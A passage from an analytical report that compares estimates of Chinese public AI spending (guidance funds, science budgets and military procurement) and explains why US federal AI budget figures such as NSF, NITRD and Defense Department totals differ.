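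Beraja and colleagues give good reason to think that the funds make substantial investments, although these estimates could suggest otherwise. They used company registration records to follow the money of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers, linking more than 90 percent of it to companies that make goods or provide services. They found that $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

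The figure people quote from their paper is larger, $912 billion. In the introduction they write that the funds "invested in 912 billion USD" in the decade to mid-2023, but in the data section they call the same figure the funds' "total capital". SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the paper by a Stanford University research centre, follows the introduction and states that the funds "have invested $912 billion". It mistakenly adds that 23 percent of this went to 1.4 million AI-related firms. The economists classified 1.4 million firms as AI, but fewer than 10,000 of them received any government fund money. The average recipient therefore got about $19 million, not the roughly $150,000 that the summary implies.

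"Total capital" is the more likely reading. At 7.1 yuan to the dollar, about the rate in mid-2023, $912 billion is 6.5 trillion yuan. Zero2IPO, one of the economists' main sources, put total raised capital in 2022 at 6.51 trillion yuan. So the $912 billion is probably the same raised capital that appears in the shortfall figures, converted into dollars, and doesn't contradict them. Chinese funds had raised commitments of about $900 billion and had announced about twice as much.

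It is less clear how much of the $912 billion the funds had paid out. If $184 billion is 23 percent of the amount invested, the funds had invested about $800 billion, or 88 percent of the capital. That rate would be much higher than in Jinan, where investment comes to less than half of the commitments. The difference may arise because Chinese registration records show the stake a shareholder has subscribed to, which the shareholder may pay for later. It may also arise because 73 percent of the money passed through intermediate funds, where it was combined with other investors' capital. If the tracing credits any of that capital to the government funds, the total is too high.

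The $184 billion is still a useful check on the 2018 estimates. Government funds' AI investment has grown steadily since 2015. If the funds invested nearly all of the $184 billion in the decade to 2023, they averaged about $18 billion a year. This is more than twice the top of Acharya and Arnold's range, but it falls between the last two rows of the table, which cover all the funds and use the broad definition of AI. The two findings differ mostly in which funds and companies they count. The low estimate suits a question about funds set up for AI and similar technologies, and the high one suits a question about state equity in any company that describes itself as doing AI, data or automation.

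Yao's *返投归零、容亏拉满* (2026), a report in the National Business Daily, cites 5,444 direct investments by state-owned investors in 2025, worth more than 600 billion yuan (about $84 billion). State-owned investors are a wider group than guidance funds, and the total covers every industry. But it counts money invested in a single year, which makes it more informative than any fund's target.

### Why the money stalls

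Some unspent money is normal because a fund's partners pay in only as its manager finds investments. The Chinese shortfalls are too large for this to explain, and they start with impossible targets. Hubei province's Yangtze River Industry Fund had a target of attracting 1 trillion yuan in total, about a third of the province's yearly economic output. A fund in Xinjiang had a target of "trillions", though the region produced less than 1 trillion yuan a year.

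Private co-investors often stay away from guidance funds. The best venture capital firms can raise money without them, and the funds set conditions on where and in what firms may invest. Matrix Partners China, a leading firm, managed more than 50 billion yuan, so a typical guidance fund offered too little to interest it. Weaker firms accept the conditions because they need the money, but they are also the least able to attract other investors. Government auditors examined 235 funds in 16 provinces and found that private capital made up only 15 percent of the money raised by 2016.

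Before 2018, banks filled part of the gap, because managers of guidance funds could borrow from state banks or sell their shares to the banks' investment products. New rules then restricted both, as part of a campaign to reduce debt in the financial system. An investment executive interviewed by researchers in 2022 blamed these rules for much of the later trouble. The fundraising share was lowest in 2018, which fits this account, although the economy was also slowing then.

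How much a government can contribute also depends on local finances. The same executive said that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu could raise up to 70 percent of a fund's target from various sources. Some poorer northern provinces announced funds even though they could raise at most 10 percent and left the fund's manager to look for the rest.

By mid-2019 local governments had set up 1,300 funds, many with overlapping aims, according to CSET. An official quoted in its report complained as early as 2016 that every province was using its funds to try to build a pharmaceutical industry, whether or not it had any pharmaceutical companies worth backing. The funds competed for the same few good companies and experienced managers, and a fund that must invest most of its money locally may not find enough suitable companies there.

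Guiyang is the capital of Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces. In 2016 the city and a state-backed insurance investment fund set up a big data fund, which they expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Zero2IPO had recorded no investment by the fund as of 2021. The province's leader, Chen Min'er, had made big data his signature policy, and companies including Apple and Tencent agreed to store data in Guizhou, but Chen moved to another post in July 2017. Few local businesses had a use for the data centres, so there were few start-ups to invest in. Officials usually leave their posts after a few years, and their successors get more credit for starting a new fund than for rescuing an old one.

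Many managers are also afraid of losing state money. Officials can be accused of squandering state assets if an investment fails, especially since Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. They therefore prefer established companies or don't invest at all, which defeats much of the purpose of a fund for risky new technology.

Investors then try to remove the remaining risk. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals give the investor a right to sell its shares back to the company, with interest, if the company misses a goal such as a stock-market listing by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. People in the industry told Yicai that such terms had pushed money towards mature projects and away from young firms. Buybacks also complicate the statistics, because a fund that gets its money back after four years can invest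 it again, so a ten-year investment total may count the same yuan twice.

### The 2025 rules and what has followed

The central government accepted most of this diagnosis in the State Council's *Guiding Opinions* of January 2025, the document in which it restricted duplicate funds and told governments not to set up funds to lure companies. The rules also require finance departments to time their contributions to match a fund's investments, so that cash doesn't sit idle. Governments may not force state-owned companies or banks to contribute, or borrow illegally to pay their own share. If a fund raises or invests money too slowly because the area lacks the industry to support it, its sponsors have to improve it, for example by changing what it invests in.

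Other provisions are meant to make managers more willing to take risks. Evaluators should no longer judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and officials who did their work properly should not be punished for a loss. The State Council also encourages governments to reduce or drop their demands for local investment.

China's planning agency followed with trial *Working Measures* (2025) in December. Each province has to list the industries that its government funds may concentrate on, and can normally revise the list only once a year. Funds may not use debt disguised as equity to add to local governments' hidden borrowing. Existing funds that overlap heavily should adjust and then close in an orderly way when their terms end, although the agency would prefer that they merge. A new fund has to join a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in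 money. If the government publishes the register in usable detail, it could eventually help outsiders a great deal, because announced funds with no cash would not be on it.

In June 2026 the State Council tightened the rules for private investment funds in general and banned disguised lending. Local governments have meanwhile been loosening the conditions on their own funds. According to Yao, Sichuan has in principle dropped local investment quotas for venture capital funds registered in the province, and lets a fund lose its entire investment in a single project. Jinan tolerates losses of up to 80 percent in its seed funds and 30 percent in its industry funds. Shanghai, however, now requires investment to keep pace where managers' fees depend on committed capital.

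Longer fund terms will make headline figures harder to interpret. Sichuan and Anhui now allow venture funds to run for up to 20 years, and Jinan has extended its funds from 10 years to 15. A 10 billion yuan fund invests 1 billion yuan a year if it spreads its money evenly over 10 years, and 500 million if it does so over 20. Longer terms are sensible for technology that takes a long time to develop, but they mean that a fund announced in 2026 may provide less money each year than one of the same size announced in 2016.

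It is too early to say whether the rules are working. In late November 2026, *政府投资基金需回归政策本源* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, criticized some local funds for still copying one another and putting size ahead of results. It attributed this to new competition rules, which had stopped local governments from offering companies cheap land and tax refunds, so some were using funds to attract them instead.

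### The case for the funds

CSET concluded in 2021 that many guidance funds were badly designed and managed, but that they were still "probably better" than the tools China would otherwise use, such as direct state ownership or cash handouts to favoured companies. With a subsidy, officials choose the company and the state doesn't get the money back. A fund can in principle let outside investors share the choice and the losses, and it gives the state part ownership of companies that succeed. Funds can also support a young company for longer than most private investors would.

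CSET had some evidence that the system could correct itself. Governments had closed poor funds, and some had hired professional managers. A finance director in the city of Weifang said companies began seeking the city's money after it partnered with investment firms, though the director had an interest in saying so. Still, the comparison with older subsidies seems fair, because nobody has shown that the subsidies were less wasteful.

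The argument is weakest on market discipline, which depends on co-investors who care about their own money. CSET itself noted that state-backed investors are less likely to keep a fund in check, and it suggested watching whether funds raised what they planned and whether their outside investors were really private. The first measure has improved, from 43 percent of fundraising targets when CSET counted to about 60 percent at the end of 2024. The second has worsened. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, when venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade.

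## Estimating how much of China's public spending is AI research

The Chinese government pays for research mainly through its science budget, which provides grants and core funding to universities, institutes and companies, so guidance funds' investments are weak evidence of how much it spends on research. The Ministry of Finance publishes that budget's total each year but gives no figure for AI.

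Analysts have to infer China's public spending on AI research from the government's R&D spending and the share of it that goes to AI. The R&D figure is fairly reliable, but the AI share is not. Two teams examined the same set of Chinese research programmes for 2018, and their estimates of the AI share of the money ranged from 0.7 to 13 percent.

### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold started from the ministry's accounts, which show that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2018. That sum includes administration, social science and public outreach, so they counted only the 64.9 billion for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196 billion for experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. The total was 436.7 billion yuan, or $63.3 billion. China's statistics bureau publishes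 its own figure for government R&D, and in 2017 the ministry's was about 13 percent higher, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about how much of the spending went to AI.

To estimate the AI share, they needed programmes that describe their projects, and they used one to represent basic research and another to represent everything else.

The first was the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research. They searched the titles and abstracts of $3.8 billion of its 2018 grants for 20 terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the money, but when they checked by hand, they found that some of the largest grants had little to do with AI. The foundation's own breakdown of its main grant programme put AI at 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. They settled on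 1 to 3 percent, which gives 0.65 to 2 billion yuan for basic AI research.

Applied research and development matter far more to the total, because governments spend almost six times as much on them. To estimate their AI share, Acharya and Arnold read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the central government invites bids for practical research projects. The calls were issued between October 2018 and August 2019 and covered 594 sub-projects with 13.6 billion yuan of planned funding. None of the sub-projects was labelled as AI, so Acharya and Arnold wrote two keyword rules to identify AI projects.

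Under the strict rule, a sub-project counted if its description mentioned artificial intelligence, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. This gave 22 sub-projects, or 3.7 percent. The loose rule also accepted words for "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics, and these words could appear in the description of the parent programme instead of the sub-project's own. This raised the count to 85, or 14.3 percent. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so the estimate assumes that each one received an equal share of its programme's money. On that assumption, AI's share of funding was 3 percent under the strict rule and 13 percent under the loose one. The upper figure was then cut to 10 percent because many of the extra projects involved building robots and smart infrastructure, and may have involved no new AI.

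About a tenth of the sample, 63 sub-projects, therefore counts as AI under one rule but not the other, and the whole estimate depends on how these are classified. A share of 3 to 10 percent means 11 to 37 billion yuan of applied AI research and development. Adding basic research brings the civilian total to 11.7 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

The defence estimate was mostly guesswork. The ministry had not assigned 308.8 billion yuan of its science total to any line, and earlier scholars had presumed that money of this kind was partly military. Acharya and Arnold calculated what military AI spending would be if all of it were. They counted 60 percent as R&D, a proportion that two of those scholars, Sun and Cao, had estimated for 2011, and assumed that the armed forces spent 1 to 10 percent of that on AI, much like civilian agencies. This gave a range of 1.8 to 19 billion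 yuan. Even the low end isn't a true minimum, because it treats all the unassigned money as military, which they considered highly unlikely.

The components add up to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending: Provisional Findings* attaches "very low certainty" to this total and asks readers not to cite the components on their own. It concludes that the Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most closer to $10 billion.

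The estimate is most useful for ruling out much larger numbers. If public AI research had reached $20 billion, governments would have had to spend more than a fifth of their R&D money on AI, even with the generous allowance for secret military research. No one examining actual programmes has found a share close to that.

### Four tests of comparability

Colvin and colleagues, writing two months later for the Institute for Defense Analyses, asked a narrower question. They wanted to know which Chinese spending an analyst could fairly set beside the US government's civilian AI research budget. To qualify, the money had to pass four tests:

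- It came from the central government.
- It went mainly to AI.
- It went mainly to R&D.
- The government was likely to pay it.

For the last test they sorted spending into four grades. "Actual" meant that the government had already spent the money, "estimated" that payment was probably under way, and "budgeted" that an established programme planned to spend the money in the coming year. "Aspirational" covered sums announced for programmes that didn't exist yet, and upper limits on spending over a programme's whole life. They graded guidance funds' targets as "budgeted" or "aspirational" at best.

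The Natural Science Foundation passed all four tests. The National Key R&D Programmes passed only in part, because the documents often don't identify which government body is paying, and local governments sponsor some of the work. Winners must also contribute matching funds, and the award notices omit the amounts. The third source included in the estimate, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Megaproject, was a large research programme dedicated to AI. It had a published budget, but outsiders could not see how much each winner received.

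Colvin and colleagues used the US government's accounting rules to decide which Chinese spending was AI, sorting the money by subject code or by reading the project descriptions. American agencies report their computing research under eleven headings, including AI, and a project belongs under AI only if no other heading covers it better. A robot with machine vision counts as robotics, a smart city as networked physical systems, and AI for defending computer networks as cybersecurity.

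They collected awards from seven programmes that made up about 70 percent of the foundation's direct research funding. Five subject codes, including those for machine learning and language processing, matched the American idea of AI. Awards under those codes totalled 210 million yuan ($32 million), or 1 percent of the money examined.

Colvin and colleagues had award notices for 1,216 projects in the National Key R&D Programmes, worth 22 billion yuan, a larger sample than Acharya and Arnold's. A keyword search of the project descriptions picked out 61 projects, but many of these had little or nothing to do with AI even though their descriptions contained the words "artificial intelligence". Only 11 projects, worth 162 million yuan ($24 million), had AI as their main subject.

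Even the AI megaproject was only partly AI research by this standard. Colvin and colleagues placed six of the 16 research tasks in its 2018 guide under other headings, such as human-computer cooperation, robotic manipulation and new sensors. If the budget of 870 million yuan was split evenly among the 16 tasks, the remaining ten received about 540 million yuan, or $82 million.

These three amounts add up to $138 million. This lower bound leaves out AI work within projects on other subjects. That work is substantial in the American figures, where the AI heading covered only about two-thirds of the civilian AI research in the 2020 budget request. But the $138 million probably overstates annual spending, because the megaproject's budget appears to cover the full life of projects meant to last three to five years. Spread over that period, the $82 million becomes $16 million to $27 million a year,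 and the total for a single year falls to about $75 million or $80 million.

### Why the two results are so far apart

Colvin and colleagues compare the results of two studies. The highest figure in one is about sixty times the only figure in the other, but the two teams disagree much less about the programmes they both examined.

| Programme, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
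| Natural Science Foundation | $32 million (1.0% of money examined) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programmes | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3–13%) |
| AI megaproject | $82 million | $131 million |
| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

When the estimates cover the same kinds of spending, the CSET total is only one and a half to just over three times as large. Acharya and Arnold reached billions by applying their percentages to the whole national budget. They used the 13.6 billion yuan of funding calls they read to represent 372 billion yuan of applied research and development, about 27 times as much. Colvin and colleagues added up only the awards and budgets they could see, and excluded defence.

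Most of the remaining difference comes from how AI is defined. Colvin and colleagues searched the key programmes by keyword, and the projects they could classify were worth about 770 million yuan, or 3.5 percent of the money. That is close to what Acharya and Arnold found with a similar search under their strict keyword rule. Colvin and colleagues then read the project descriptions and excluded those that belonged in other categories under the American rules, which reduced the share to 0.7 percent.

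Applying each definition to the same 436.7 billion yuan shows how much depends on it.

| Definition of AI | Basic research | Applied research and development | Civilian total, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government heading (Colvin and colleagues' shares) | 1% | 0.7% | about $0.5 billion |
| Strict keywords | 1% | 3% | $1.7 billion |
| Loose keywords, as published after rounding down | 3% | 10% | $5.7 billion |
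| Loose keywords, share of money | 3% | 13% | about $7.3 billion |
| Loose keywords, share of sub-projects | 3% | 14.3% | about $8.0 billion |

Colvin and colleagues declined to make the calculation in the first row because they held that nobody could credibly estimate a national total. The foundation and the key programmes together accounted for only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D, and they were among the most transparent parts of the system because researchers competed for the money in public. Most of the other 90 percent reached institutes and universities through less transparent channels, such as core funding for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Colvin and colleagues had also deliberately chosen programmes known to support AI, so the AI percentages they found were a doubtful guide to the rest of the spending.

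Colvin and colleagues were wary of comparing even single agencies. Grants from the US National Science Foundation can cover up to two months of a senior researcher's salary, while grants from its Chinese counterpart can't pay senior researchers at all. A Chinese grant of the same size therefore leaves more for equipment and students, and the salary appears in another budget.

They are right that the estimates are imprecise, but their objection is weaker against the order of magnitude. If analysts picked programmes that were unusually rich in AI, the true national share is lower than their estimates, which supports the CSET conclusion by making totals in the tens of billions even less likely. The estimates could instead be too low for local budgets, since Colvin and colleagues thought that local governments might outspend the central government on AI research. But the 436.7 billion yuan already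 includes local R&D, and AI's share of local R&D would have to be very high to change this conclusion.

The American heading suits comparisons with a US figure that agencies compiled under the same heading. It is a poor measure of how much China spent on research in which AI was a main part, because it excludes projects that most people would count, such as those on robot vision. The strict keyword rule probably comes closest to measuring that spending, and it would put civilian public AI research in 2018 at under $2 billion.

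### Military spending

Defence is the largest gap in both studies, and CSET later tried to fill it with procurement records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) draws on 66,207 notices that China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and state-owned defence companies issued between April and November 2020. These included 18,354 public contract awards, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. A search of the project names for 14 keywords found 523 contracts. The researchers discarded 180, including some where "learning" referred to military education, which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the awards.

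China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a breakdown, 41 percent went to equipment. Applying that share to 2021 gives about $86 billion for equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion. CSET called this a minimum, reasoning that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and that much spending on a new technology goes to research before anyone buys equipment.

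The $1.6 billion estimate is less certain than the word "floor" suggests, because it treats 1.9 percent, a share of contracts, as a share of money. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price, and the average was $240,000. If the others were similar, the AI contracts were worth about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $125 million a year. The $1.6 billion estimate assumes that AI's share of spending is the same for warships and missiles as for small public purchases. The true share could be lower, since a few large weapons take up much of any equipment budget, but it could also be higher. Among the five main service branches alone, about one in 20 public equipment contracts was for AI, and that share of the budget would be $4.3 billion.

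CSET paired the $1.6 billion with the $2.7 billion upper limit from the 2019 study and concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was in the low billions. The conclusion is plausible, but the $1.6 billion is an estimate of equipment purchases around 2020 and the $2.7 billion is an estimate of research spending in 2018, so they aren't the ends of one range. A full military total would add research and equipment.

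*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers a newer and much larger collection of contracts. The researchers used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Their definition was broad, covering virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as drones and language models. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over the two years.

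The collection is missing some notices from the first four months of 2023 and all classified contracts. If the notices without a price were about as large as the rest, public awards were worth roughly $0.4 billion a year. Such awards grew from 1,039, worth $162.8 million, between May and December of 2023 to 1,249, worth $183.2 million, in the same months of 2024. The average contract with a known value was about $256,000, hardly more than in 2020. *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) found that most of the PLA's requests for AI proposals also had small budgets, with deadlines of three to six months.

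These contracts give a reliable minimum for what the PLA buys openly, often from small private companies, but they can't show what a classified programme for an autonomous submarine costs. Estimating a total still requires multiplying an AI share by the defence budget, whose size is disputed. The official figure for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, or $245.2 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026). *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts the 2024 total at $471 billion after including off-budget items and adjusting for lower Chinese prices, with about 30 percent of it outside the official budget. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) estimated about $500 billion for 2020 alone.

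CSET's method gives about $1.9 billion of spending on AI equipment when applied to the official 2025 budget, and about $3.7 billion when applied to a $471 billion budget. Both figures use an AI share from 2020, before the PLA began buying language models, so current spending is probably higher.

### Estimates since 2024

The 2018 figures predate large language models, and the science budget has grown by half since then. China's 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, 95.9 billion more than the year before, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). There are many newer estimates of Chinese AI spending, but most count something other than government research.

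The largest estimate comes from Bank of America. In 2025 its analysts forecast that China's AI capital expenditure would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) that year, up to 48 percent more than in 2024, as Fintech News Hong Kong reported. They expected the government to provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of it, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Capital expenditure pays for things like data centres, servers and chips, and includes little of what a science ministry would call research. It also leaves out many things that research grants pay for.

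The government part is also hard to reconcile with China's budget, because 400 billion yuan is almost a third of all the money the 2025 budget provided for science and technology. Most of it must therefore come from somewhere else, probably state-owned companies.

In another forecast, researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, China Banking News reported. Adding the bank's 400 billion yuan from government gives 890 billion, well above the bank's own total. The three operators are state-controlled, so the most likely explanation is that one forecast counts their data centres as corporate spending and the other as government spending. If the Renmin figure is right and everything else in the bank's total is public, the government's part falls to between 110 and 210 billion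 yuan, or $15 billion to $29 billion. This is a rough subtraction across two sources with different definitions, but it also suggests that much of the $56 billion may depend on whether the operators' spending counts as government spending.

Studies of China's science budgets measure research spending more directly, but most do not estimate a total for AI. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gave 2023 budgets of 170 billion yuan for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 42.8 billion for the Natural Science Foundation, the two largest funders of basic research. The foundation's budget had been 30.7 billion in 2018. Luong listed the AI topics the foundation supports and noted that it planned to fund six basic research projects on generative AI, but gave no total for AI spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most widely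 used annual survey of AI, analyses public AI contracts and grants only in the United States and Europe. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that, for China, the index uses Beraja and colleagues' figure of $184 billion in guidance-fund investment.

Without a newer count, the best available method is to apply the 2018 approach to 2025 spending. If governments spent about 52 percent of the 2025 science budget on R&D, as they did in 2018, they spent around 650 billion yuan. At Acharya and Arnold's shares, between 18 and 58 billion yuan of that was AI research, or $2.5 billion to $8 billion. The shares have almost certainly risen, though nobody has published by how much. Doubling them gives $5 billion to $16 billion. For the total to reach $20 billion, AI would have to make up about 22 percent of all civilian government R&D, which still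 looks too high, though less implausible than it did in 2018.

Growth in AI spending doesn't necessarily mean the Chinese state is spending more on technology overall. RAND, a US research institute, found in 2026 that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement had levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. Its figures cover industrial policy in general. If AI is receiving more, some of the money has probably come from other industries.

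| What is counted | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI contracts in public notices | about $0.4 billion | PLA awards, 2023–24 |
| Military AI equipment, including secret purchases | $2–4 billion | 2020 share of contracts, recent defence budgets |
| Civilian government AI research, US definition | under $1 billion | Colvin and colleagues' 2018 shares, 2025 budget |
| Civilian government AI research, broader definitions | $2.5–16 billion | Acharya and Arnold's 2018 shares, unchanged or doubled, 2025 budget |
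| Government AI infrastructure | $15–56 billion | Forecasts for 2025 |

The best current range for civilian research is $2.5 billion to $16 billion a year at market exchange rates, with the middle more likely than either end. Public AI spending of every kind, including infrastructure and military equipment, is probably between $20 billion and $75 billion. This wider range excludes guidance funds' share purchases, because companies may spend the proceeds on data centres already counted. It also excludes military research, for which the only estimate is the 2019 guess. Infrastructure makes up about three-quarters of the total at both ends of the range, so most of the uncertainty is about state-backed data centres and very little is about laboratories.

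## How US federal AI budgets are counted

Analysts usually measure Chinese AI spending against American figures, which are easier to check. Congress approves the money in public, and Colvin and colleagues considered the government's count of AI research the best data on federal spending. But official US figures for the same year can differ by billions of dollars, because some come from proposals and others from laws, and because agencies define AI differently.

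The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

### One agency's budget, stage by stage

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. In the official count for fiscal 2024, it classified more money as AI funding than any other civilian agency.

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to revive American chip-making and expand research, and newspapers often called it a $280 billion law. The act appropriated only about $53 billion, mostly for chip factories. It authorized most of the rest, which Congress would still have to appropriate. A spokesperson for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told FedScoop that programmes such as the manufacturing incentives had received their full appropriation in the act, but that the agency would have to keep asking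 Congress to fund the others.

Congress has provided much less than it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act. Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* reports that the act authorised $26.8 billion for the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science in fiscal 2024, and that appropriations fell more than $8 billion short, or about 30 percent. The same group's *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* reports that the regional technology hubs programme received $500 million of an authorised $10 billion in fiscal 2023. The $10 billion was meant to last five years, so Congress provided a quarter of the $2 billion average for one year.

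The NSF's fiscal 2026 budget went through nearly every stage, and the figure was different at each one. Most of the amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* or are calculated from its comparisons.

| Stage | Date | NSF budget for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization in the CHIPS and Science Act | August 2022 | $17.8 billion |
| President's request | May 2025 | $3.9 billion |
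| House committee's bill | September 2025 | $7.0 billion |
| Temporary funding law | November 2025 | 2025 rate, about $9.1 billion a year |
| Full-year appropriation | Early 2026 | $8.75 billion |

The authorization was more than four times the request, but neither provided any money for research. The final appropriation was about half of what the act had authorized.

The agency still had to commit the $8.75 billion. Griffin (2026), in *Congress Funded Science — But Agencies Aren't Spending the Money*, reported in March that the NSF's awards were down by almost half. Griffin writes for a company that sells help with grant applications, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Fewer awards also do not necessarily mean less money, since an agency can commit several years of a grant at once. But a budget table would not show such a slowdown, because the appropriation stays the same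 whether or not the agency signs any grants. Payments come later still, as universities hire people, buy equipment and claim the cost.

### The annual count of AI research

Most analysts measure how much of federal budgets goes to AI using figures from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. NITRD began counting AI separately with the budget request for fiscal 2020, after an executive order required agencies to account for it in a standard way. The first count came to $973.5 million, with $654.4 million under the new AI heading and $319.1 million for AI work under other headings.

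Agencies classify their own projects, and the line between AI and other categories can be fine. For example, NITRD counts chips optimised for neural networks as AI but puts general research on brain-inspired computing under high-capability computing. Agencies then estimate how much of the work in other categories also contributes to AI. All of a robotics project's funding appears under robotics, and the AI portion appears again in a separate table, so adding the full AI total to the robotics total counts that portion twice.

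The latest totals are in NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). The last column below subtracts the Defense Department's share, including its research agency, DARPA, to give a roughly civilian figure.

| Fiscal year | What the figure is | AI heading | AI under other headings | Total | Without the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Final budget authority | $2,237.0 million | $1,674.3 million | $3,911.3 million | $3,105.7 million |
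| 2025 | Estimate from enacted appropriations | $2,357.4 million | $1,833.9 million | $4,191.3 million | $3,336.8 million |
| 2026 | President's request | $1,834.0 million | $988.8 million | $2,822.8 million | $2,186.7 million |

NITRD labels the 2024 figures "actual", but they are the amounts Congress allowed agencies to commit. It publishes no total for what agencies obligated or paid out on AI, so the table doesn't show how much the government spent.

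The 2026 row shows the White House's request, which Congress has largely superseded. The White House sent its budget to Congress in May 2025, and NITRD published the breakdown a year later, after Congress had passed the year's appropriations. The request would have cut AI research by a third from 2025, including a cut from $890 million to $517 million at the NSF. But Congress gave the NSF more than twice the overall budget that the White House had asked for, so final AI funding for 2026 is probably well above the announced $2.8 billion.

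The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for more than half of the AI money under other headings, with $979.8 million of the $1,674.3 million in 2024. The supplement's tables imply that NIH counted 40.3 percent of its research on large-scale data as AI in 2024, and the share is the same in the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request. The shares for NIH's other headings also barely change. NIH seems to apply fixed percentages to broad budget lines rather than review the projects each year. If so, the count would miss any spread of AI through medical research since NIH chose the percentages. Changing the percentage for large-scale data by ten percentage points would change the 2024 total by about $130 million.

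NITRD has also published two different totals for fiscal 2024. Its website gives $2,977.5 million, and the newer supplement gives 31 percent more. The difference is probably due to defence research, because NITRD describes the website figures as nondefence, while the supplement's tables include the Defense Department. Without that department, the newer total is within about 4 percent of the older one. Even then, the amounts under some headings differ by $200 million or more, and the website lists a few defence offices as contributors. Supplemental appropriations are too small to explain the gap, since all those NITRD reports for the year come to about $224 million. It is safest not to build a trend from both series.

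Reported civilian funding for AI research has roughly tripled since the first count, from just under $1 billion to more than $3 billion. Some of that growth probably comes from agencies learning to report AI work they were already funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* puts the whole federal R&D budget at $192.2 billion in 2025. The AI heading was only about 1.2 percent of that, slightly more than the share analysts found when they applied the same heading to Chinese programmes.

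The White House's 2027 budget request also mixed growth with cuts, proposing $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent reduction in nondefence research (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The supercomputer figure could support a headline about rising AI investment even if total AI research funding fell.

### Why defence totals vary so much

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is probably the government's largest buyer of AI, but its AI total is the least certain. Analysts can usually classify a civilian research grant from its title and summary. Military AI is often one component of an aircraft, missile or maintenance program, and the budget lists the larger item without a separate figure for the AI.

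Congress told the Department of Defense in late 2020 to inventory its AI work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). GAO reported that the department's Joint AI Center had found 685 projects and budget lines that included AI, but could not give Congress an overall AI budget because AI had no budget line of its own. The inventory omitted classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, including the center's own operating budget. The center could not estimate how many activities were missing.

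The department's accounting rules made the gap hard to close because they exempted organisations from reporting information technology embedded in weapon systems. GAO also surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI. The department requested $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022, but this covered the center and some other investments, and an official told GAO that it was not the total.

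The department has since agreed on common terms and drawn up a plan for its inventory and budget data, so GAO has closed those recommendations as implemented, but the plan doesn't mean that a reliable total exists. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February on another GAO study, in which the Pentagon's research office estimated that it knew of only 70 to 80 percent of what the military services were developing in fields including AI. The department's accounting problems go well beyond AI. It failed its ninth audit in November 2026, and officials hope for a clean audit in 2028.

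The newest budget figures are far larger than earlier ones and cover different things. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists a combined $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control (the systems that link commanders, sensors and weapons). Of this, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" and $6.8 billion is for AI integration.

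According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the $46 billion would buy computing infrastructure, including regional computing centres and portable units for use near the front. Little of this is research, so the figure isn't comparable with NITRD's. It is closer to the forecasts of Chinese state spending on data centres, although those cover a whole economy rather than one military. The $46 billion doesn't include Stargate, a privately financed data-centre venture.

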